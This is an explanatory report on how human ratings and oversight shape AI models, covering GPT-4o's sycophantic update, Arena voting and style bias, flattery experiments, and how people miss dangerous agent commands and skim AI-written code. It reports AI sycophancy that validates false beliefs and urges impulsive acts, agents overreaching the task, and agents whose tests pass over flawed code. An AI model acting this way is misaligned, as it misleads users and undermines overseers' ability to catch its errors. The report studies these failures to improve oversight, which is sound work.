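On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

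In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account followed on May 2. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favor agreeable answers, and the company believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

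To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights or compare versions trained with and without the thumbs data, so it's uncertain how much the ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

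OpenAI's automated tests gave good results before the launch. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they use it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some experienced staff who try out new models by hand said this one "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

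The users and the experts may have judged the model differently because of how much of it they saw, rather than how careful they were. A thumbs-up usually applies to one answer, and a single warm answer can seem reasonable. Excessive warmth is easier to notice over many conversations, and the expert testers had spent a long time with the model. User feedback was also among the signals that staff were watching in the two days before they withdrew the update, so ordinary users may have helped to catch the problem as well as to cause it.

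Afterward, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI didn't promise in either account to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but in the first it promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

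### How Arena collects votes

Visitors to Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ask their own questions and learn the models' names only after they vote, according to *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site. This keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. Lerman describes an experiment without such a precaution, MusicLab, in which a website ranked songs by earlier downloads. Early favorites attracted still more downloads, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its popularity.

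LMArena argues that anonymous models, varied questions and a changing crowd of users reduce bias. However, its voters are self-selected. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 3 million votes and tens of millions of pairings, so users voted on fewer than one pairing in five. They may be more likely to vote when an answer delights or annoys them.

The harshest critic of these votes is Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so has a commercial interest in the argument. It says that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and have "the attention span of the average TikTok user". A typical reader gets through about eight words in two seconds. Surge AI gives no timings to support the figure and no evidence about the voters' media habits.

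Surge AI's stronger evidence is a review of 500 votes, in which it disagreed with 52%. By comparison, two of PreferRead's paid raters disagreed with each other about 37.5% of the time. Arena's voters can call a tie or reject both answers, which leaves more room to disagree than a simple choice between two answers. With only two choices, 52% disagreement would be about as bad as tossing a coin. Surge AI also doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes.

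In one of its examples, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. The voter may have skimmed, or may have read both answers and trusted the more confident one. People often ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answer, so reading closely doesn't always help them spot a mistake.

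Arena votes do reward ability as well as polish. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used Arena data to estimate how much users gain from better models. Improvements in the models' intelligence account for 61% of the gain for the average user, and 71% for coding. Those shares would be hard to explain if voters chose mainly by polish.

People might vote more carefully if they had to keep using the model they chose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that collects comparisons during people's ordinary chats and then encourages them to switch to the model they preferred. Someone who picks a charming but useless answer may end up working with the model that wrote it, which is a plausible reason to read more closely, though users can refuse the switch.

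### Correcting for length and tone

Arena has tried to separate what its voters think of an answer's content from what they think of its style. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

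where γ measures how much voters favor length. Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens get a value of only about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33.

Suppose two models are equally good, but A's answers are 600 tokens long and B's are 200, so the relative difference in length is 0.5. If γ is 0.8, the log-odds are 0.4 and A wins about 60% of the votes. The ordinary formula would give A a higher score, while the corrected one attributes the whole advantage to length. The corrected formula can separate the effect of length from that of quality because the length gap between two models varies from one question to the next.

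The full correction also covered headers, bold type and lists, but length mattered most. With this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

In 2025, Arena added emojis and tone to its analysis, using a language model to classify how enthusiastic each chatbot sounded. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

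These results show that style and votes are correlated, but they don't show that voters were careless. A longer answer may contain a worked solution that a careful reader values, so the correction may discount some real quality along with the padding. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and planned randomized trials to address it. The correction also applies only to the ranking, so a company that trains on the votes themselves still gets the preference for length and cheerfulness unless it makes its own adjustment.

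Developers have deliberately catered to these tastes. The Decoder reports that Meta acknowledged using a version of its Llama 4 model optimized for Arena, and that the ordinary version did significantly worse there. According to Surge AI, when the optimized version was asked the time, it produced bullet points, bold type and emojis but no answer. In remarks quoted by Willison, Mark Zuckerberg said the version Meta released to the public ranked lower because it wasn't tuned for Arena.

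A separate complaint concerns private testing. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. One had tested 27 versions. Arena replied that the paper's claimed gains of 100 points or more came from a simulation with arbitrary numbers. By Arena's own analysis, a company testing 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. On the standard Elo scale, 11 points raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 51.6%, while 100 points raise it to 64%.

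Arena's reply deals with versions that score well by luck, but not with a version that wins because voters enjoy its style.

### Flattery in controlled experiments

People also prefer flattery in experiments where researchers control what they see. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, 1,605 people read about a dispute from a Reddit forum and imagined being the person the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. Each then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to approve or disapprove of what they had done.

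Participants who got the flattering version rated its quality 9% to 15% higher, depending on the experiment. Where the researchers compared the other ratings as percentages, participants trusted the model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. In the live chats, the flattery also made them feel 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

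Inattention doesn't explain these results well. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants in the first experiment had to move through the text one paragraph at a time, couldn't copy and paste, and had to write their impression of the reply. Only 28 of 832 failed an attention check, and the researchers excluded them. Even if some of the others skimmed, they clearly noticed whether the reply sided with them.

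Closer reading might not have revealed the flattery either. Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The flattering chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, but omissions are harder to notice than what a reply actually says.

The comparison is weakened by the critical chatbot's instructions in the live chats, which were to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked being scolded more than they liked being flattered, and a tactful but honest reply might have got better ratings. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

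The experiments give no sign that media habits create the preference for flattery. Cheng and colleagues recorded traits including people's age, personality and use of AI, and none significantly changed how much people preferred the flattering version. If feeds had made people like flattery, one might expect younger adults to like it more. But age is a rough proxy for media use, which the researchers didn't measure.

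Mitchell and colleagues also warn that exchanges that feel helpful can weaken the skepticism people need to catch an AI system's mistakes. The rise in trust fits this concern, though Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether participants checked later answers less carefully.

### Return visits and time spent

A chatbot company can also learn from how people behave when they don't rate anything. OpenAI says it looks at "usage patterns", among other things, in A/B tests. The newsletter Interconnects takes this to include engagement time, but the phrase could also cover how often people return or which features they use.

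Using such figures to choose between versions can have a similar effect to training a model to keep people talking. Suppose a company builds ten versions of a chatbot that differ slightly in how flattering they are, and launches the one people use most. On average, the most-used of ten versions will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in usage. If usage and flattery have a correlation of 0.3, the launched version will on average be about 0.46 standard deviations more flattering than the mean. Repeating this with each release would make the chatbot more flattering over time, even though nobody had chosen that as a goal.

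Longer-term measures don't necessarily solve this. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but the promise doesn't specify how the company would measure it. If OpenAI counted return visits, it might still reward flattery, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the flattering model.

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. The GPT-4o case is partial evidence against this, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days even though its A/B tests had looked good. But the sycophancy was obvious enough for staff to notice quickly. A subtler change, the kind repeated selection would produce, might attract no complaints.

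### Approval in real conversations

The analysis of real conversations that McNeill cites comes mainly from researchers at Anthropic, who examined the company's own chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify conversations by their potential to disempower the user in three ways:

- distorting beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion
- replacing the user's moral judgment, for example by declaring a partner toxic
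- taking over personal decisions, for example by writing a breakup message for the user to send

Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of those about software development.

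To study approval, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds and across subjects.

Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers defined the categories. A user who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as handing over moral judgment, and would probably approve of almost any answer. Sharma and colleagues also note that they didn't know how the same users would have rated a different reply. The results therefore show that developers can't rely on approval ratings to identify these conversations, but not that the disempowering content caused the approval.

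This problem could grow as models improve. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose during the period. Sharma and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users leave fewer ratings about those mistakes and personal conversations make up more of the feedback. If so, thumbs data would increasingly reflect whether people felt validated, even if users were as attentive as before.

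The researchers also tested whether a reward model favors the same replies as users. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used an Anthropic reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The reward model apparently didn't favor disempowering replies as strongly as users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it also did little to discourage them. The AI that judged whether answers were disempowering was sometimes inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

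### Whether closer reading would help

People might choose flattering answers because they react to flattery at a glance or because they like it even after careful thought. Xing's formula shows how to tell these apart by giving each its own term. The log-odds of a choice equal a default leaning, which covers the quick reaction, plus attention times the difference a rater would see after full deliberation.

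Suppose people have a default leaning of 0.8 toward a flattering answer, but full deliberation would favor an honest one by 1.5. Alternatively, suppose they have no default leaning and prefer the flattering answer by 0.8 on full deliberation. The formula predicts how many of them choose flattery:

| Why flattery appeals | Skimming (attention 0.2) | Close reading (attention 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| It attracts people at a glance | 62% | 33% |
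| People like it even on reflection | 54% | 69% |

In the first case, a decline in attention would make the feedback worse, and giving raters more time would improve it. In the second, more careful reading would lead more people to choose flattery. An experiment that randomly assigned how long people read could distinguish the two. Cheng and colleagues didn't vary reading time, but their participants preferred flattery even though they had to read slowly, which fits the second case better.

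Raters may respond differently to polish than to flattery. When Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated features such as jargon and length, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated answers. But in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts judge deliberately flawed answers, and those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Readers can see at once that an answer is short or ungrammatical, but they need knowledge as well as attention to recognize a false statement.

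Asking for ratings later might help more than asking people to read more closely. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent messages written by the AI and later told it they regretted doing so, commonly complaining that "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted against their own values like this got much lower approval than average. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one way to identify these cases, but it suggests that people revise their opinion of an answer after seeing its consequences.

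Users still gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had come to believe something false, and most of them expressed no regret. Someone whose AI-written message ends a friendship quickly finds out that it was a mistake, but someone who has become wrongly convinced that the neighbors are spying on them may never find out, and might give the chatbot another thumbs-up a month later.

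## Attention when people approve and review AI agents' work

A person who approves an AI agent's actions usually has less to read at a time than a rater comparing two answers, but may have to decide hundreds of times a day. Researchers studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed, and found several ways oversight can fail even when the overseer's attention is unimpaired.

### Three failures known before AI agents

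Eliav traces the vigilance decrement to Mackworth's work in 1948. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report the rare double steps. They missed more of these the longer they watched. This decline happens within a session and rest helps, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks for people who oversee agents.

Bainbridge's irony of automation is that people who leave work to a machine become less able to step in when it fails. This loss of ability affects only the work that the machine has taken over, so a developer who no longer understands code that an agent wrote may still read a contract well.

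Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect even a rested expert who has just started work. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a related anchoring effect, in which people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

By contrast, a lasting loss of attention caused by media would affect people from the first prompt of the day, on any task that takes concentration, with or without AI, and a break wouldn't cure it. But someone whose sustained attention was already weak might also tire sooner, so a steep decline during a session doesn't rule out a contribution from media.

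### Approving one command after another

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and defines approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving." Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later acceptance rate of 97%.

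A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If only one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. To measure attention, someone has to plant commands that a careful user would reject.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when approving an AI agent's actions. The 1,053 paid professional testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, which now replaces most permission requests, blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the automated check missed.

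Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The vigilance decrement predicts a decline like this, but it could also arise if people who approve everything quickly get through the most requests. Fatigue within the session can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, and some may not have recognized the danger. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it had an interest in human review looking poor.

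Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. This difference is hard to explain if users have generally lost the ability to read what is in front of them. Some of it may have nothing to do with attention, since people can reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way.

The requests themselves also give people little to read. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission requests in working products show a raw command on a single line, while people get more information when they approve plans or edits to files. A command can also hide its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. User review was a factor in 105 of the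 290 problem reports examined there. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request hadn't told them enough. (Some reports involved both.)

People did better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who decided on actions as they came up stopped about 60% of those that went beyond the task, approving 96 of 238 (40.3%). The actions and participants were different from Anthropic's, so the gap between 60% and 14% has no single clear cause, but it suggests that how often people miss bad actions depends a lot on the circumstances.

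A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that a user trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. If a developer trained on such approvals as signs of satisfaction, agents could learn to be easy to approve, which is the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

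### Treating plans and passing tests as proof

Reviewing finished work takes more reading than approving a command, and developers have found ways to avoid much of it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Few watched an agent while it worked. Most relied on reviewing the result, where the researchers identified four shortcuts:

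- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct
- glancing over the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble
- trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects

The last shortcut is close to automation bias, and it fails when people most need help. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". They may have paid full attention and still lacked the knowledge to spot a mistake.

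Other interviews illustrate Bainbridge's irony. One developer who just wanted to change a font size first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code, because an agent had written it.

Tests are a more reasonable substitute for reading the code, but only if they cover what matters. An agent that misunderstands a request can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass. Several of the developers knew that skipping the code depended on having good tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code at all.

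Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, not as laziness. The interviews partly support this view, since developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. However, the evidence is the developers' own accounts of what they do, and they mostly gave agents small tasks.

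In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four engaged closely with the planning. While the agent worked, two looked around the room, and one made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterward, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

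With four people and one task, this is more an illustration than a measurement. A sensible reviewer might also ignore the number of functions, since the finished spreadsheet was easier to check. But only two engineers could adequately assess whether the script would handle unusual cases, which is more worrying because one correct spreadsheet can't show whether it would.

### A company that doubled its output

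If careless review were letting through a lot of bad work, the problem should show up where agents write most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the codebase.

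Among the 564 developers with enough months of data, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end. Over the study period, review changed as well:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

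The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, so the counts changed differently from these shares. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company later produced 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a fixed amount of careful attention spread over more work than a decline in attention, since the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Reviewers can also read a change closely and approve it without comment, so the doubling doesn't show how many they approved without a careful read.

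He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, but the study doesn't report the share of changes that were later reverted. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next week or two than with a new feature.

Counting reverts misses many problems. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, which may take longer with fewer people reading the code. Even then, they often fix the fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers estimate that in this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but the data don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Code can also become harder to maintain while still working correctly.

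Rapid growth can also hide faults. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a month and reverts 2% of them, always six months later. If it doubles its output, it still makes only two reverts a month for the next six months, so its revert rate falls to about 1% even if the new code is worse. Real reverts often come much sooner, but He and colleagues themselves warn that growing volume dilutes the revert rate and that the rate misses defects, outages and maintenance problems.

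### Whether reviewers treat AI's code differently

The same study found little evidence that reviewers approve code with less scrutiny because an AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the final decision. A separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

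These come closest to measuring review time, but they don't show how long anyone spent reading. For example, a pull request can wait two days before a reviewer looks at it for two minutes.

AI-written code seems to get less scrutiny in public projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI were closed without an explicit review.

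Part of the difference in how often people review AI-assisted pull requests may come from who submits them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations working on AI. People consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before agents, so AI can't account for all of the difference between them and other contributors. The steady 80% is also evidence against a general decline in developers' willingness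 to review.

### Whether using AI weakens thinking

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI also wears down the overseer's abilities over time, and cite several studies of people who use AI for other work. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, but people would be expected to use their brains less during a task when they hand over part of it. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which they switched conditions, so the study is very weak evidence of lasting harm.

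Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking. The study measured each person only once, so it can't show that AI use caused the lower scores. People who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more, as distractible people may watch more short videos.

A study of doctors gives stronger evidence because it measured their real work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. When doctors worked without the system, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterward. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. If AI caused the drop, it weakened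 a specific skill, as Bainbridge's argument predicts, but the doctors wouldn't necessarily have done worse on a general test of attention.

### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

European law already treats automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, as a risk. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own automation bias, and override or stop the system. The requirement doesn't generally cover coding assistants or people who rate chatbot answers.

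Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do what they require at every decision. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they saw, even though they could have rejected it.

Under the original Act, the duty would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The current text of the law gives the date that applies.

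## What makes raters read closely, and how far training can do without them

Telling raters to read closely isn't enough, but developers can change the task, the pay or the checks and measure the effect. The results are also evidence about why raters read badly. If raters start reading carefully as soon as someone checks their work, they can't have lost the ability. Improvement after a change that makes reading easier, such as a clearer layout, is weaker evidence that they still have it, because such a change could also help raters whose attention has got worse.

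### Making people show they have read

Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, changed workers' behavior a great deal without paying them more. They offered MTurk workers 5 cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article, and compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. In the first run, workers also had to suggest improvements to the article. Almost half of these suggestions (48.6%) were useless, such as "None", and 30.5% of the ratings took less than a minute.

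In the second run, workers first had to count the article's references, images and sections and give four to six keywords that summed it up. The researchers could check these answers, and inventing believable ones took about as much effort as doing the job. The median time rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds, and useless responses fell to 2.5%. Since the pay was still 5 cents, typical earnings dropped from $2 an hour to about 73 cents.

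Kittur and colleagues didn't randomly assign workers to the two versions, so some careless workers may have seen the harder task and skipped it. Eight people had produced 73% of the suspect ratings in the first run, so losing a few of them would have cut the number of suspect ratings sharply. Workers also spent some of the extra time counting rather than reading. The correlation with the administrators' ratings rose from 0.50 to 0.66, but with only 14 articles the rise could be chance. Even so, careless work was common on MTurk ten years before TikTok's worldwide launch, and a new set of questions removed most of the visible signs of it.

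De Langis and colleagues similarly suggest that raters comparing two answers be asked comprehension questions about the later part of each, which raters often skip. They didn't test the idea. It would probably get people to read further, though some would search for the one fact they needed and others would ask a chatbot. The questions could also change what raters care about. Someone who has just had to find the maximum dose in two medical answers will probably give the dose more weight when choosing between them. That is welcome if the dose matters most, but the developer has partly decided the result by choosing what to ask about.

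### Hidden test questions and bonuses

A developer can also mix in comparisons whose better answer it already knows, often called golden questions, and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a good golden question must have a clear answer and look like all the other questions. They find candidates by picking the pairs on which a reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

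They tested this on 90 people from Prolific, who each judged which answer was safer in nine pairs. Two of the nine were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 of the raters, the tests looked like ordinary comparisons. For the other 45, the same two pairs included an instruction to pick a particular answer, as in a standard attention check. The researchers then compared accuracy on the remaining seven pairs:

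| Type of test | Passed both | Failed at least one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looks like an ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Raters who passed the hidden tests were 11 points more accurate than those who failed, compared with a gap of 7 points for the obvious tests. With so few people, the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance. Raters who failed a hidden test were still far from clicking at random. If they were as accurate as the others when they read and guessed when they didn't, they guessed about a quarter of the time.

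The experiment shows that hidden tests can help a company decide whose labels to keep. It doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because every rater was offered it.

The tests were also easy. In both pairs, one answer refused a harmful request in its opening sentence and the other started to help, so a rater could pass after reading only the openings. Such tests catch raters who read nothing, but not those who stop halfway, and PreferRead suggests that stopping halfway is more typical. Using a reward model to choose the tests creates another risk. If the model has learned to favor long answers, its confidence may be highest on pairs where the longer answer won, and the company would then pay bonuses to raters who share the bias. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts check the selection, which would help if the experts read the answers in full.

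Their mathematical analysis concerns how raters respond to the bonus itself. One might expect that with enough test questions, a company could measure effort almost perfectly and get the effort it wants. But raters can adjust too. Suppose the bonus requires 80% correct, and a rater can achieve 90% with full effort or 84% with somewhat less:

| Rater's accuracy | Chance of a bonus with 20 tests | Chance of a bonus with 400 tests |
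|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 84% | 79% | 99% |

With 20 tests, easing off substantially lowers the rater's chance of the bonus. With 400, it barely lowers that chance, so the company has to move the pass mark closer to the accuracy it wants. The company therefore does worse than it would if it could see effort directly, and this shortfall shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for n tests. Going from 25 tests to 100 makes it about 2.4 times smaller.

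Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *How Humans Help LLMs* that pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better than a single bonus. With steadily rising pay, the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of tests. These results assume raters who know exactly how their effort affects their pay. Real raters may not work that out, or may stay careful out of pride.

The same paper offers a way to check raters on questions with no agreed answer, which is to ask them the same question twice and see whether their choice changes. Suppose a careful rater always repeats the same choice but agrees with an expert only 70% of the time, because tastes differ, while a careless rater flips a coin. Someone who is careful 90% of the time will repeat a choice 90.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for someone who is careful half the time. They would agree with the expert 68% and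 60% of the time, a smaller gap, so the company would need many more comparisons to tell them apart by their agreement with the expert.

Liu, Wang and colleagues illustrate their theory with real preference data, but their model assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading would be perfectly consistent and earn the full bonus.

### Clear rules compared with extra pay

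*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) tested whether a bonus makes people label images more accurately. All 307 participants earned £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. The study also randomly varied the instructions, using the legal distinction between rules and standards. "Don't drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "don't drive at excessive speed" is a standard, which leaves drivers to work out what counts as excessive.

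People with clear rules were 14% more accurate than people with a vague standard, while the bonus raised accuracy by only 3%. Those who had both were right about 87% of the time and evidently took more care, spending 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than those who had neither.

Offering two thirds more money made little difference, which suggests that low pay isn't the main problem. The result fits better with Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that many bad labels come from unclear questions. Pay might matter more for long texts, though, because skimming two long answers can save a rater several minutes, compared with a second or two for an image.

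Laux and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that agree that pay improves performance on uninteresting tasks and disagree only about interesting ones. Santy and colleagues worry that pay can crowd out people's own interest, but rating work is probably too uninteresting for this to matter much.

A developer can write a clear rule for whether a picture counts as violent, but a rule for which of two poems is better would replace the rater's taste with the developer's. That may be acceptable for safety, where a company wants its own policy applied, but not when the company wants to learn what people like.

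### Splitting answers into claims

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, tried to make the comparison itself easier. Their interface works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each. A sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about acting, writing and directing.
2. Another model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and the interface shows the less relevant ones in lighter gray.
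3. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, with a keyword on each line. When raters point at a claim, the interface highlights the matching one.

The full answers stay available, and raters can fold the claims away.

The researchers first tried splitting the text with simulated raters. A language model scored the answers, and a formula turned the scores into choices that were more or less erratic. Splitting helped most when the choices were erratic. This was a reason to test the interface on people, but simulated raters can't show how real people read.

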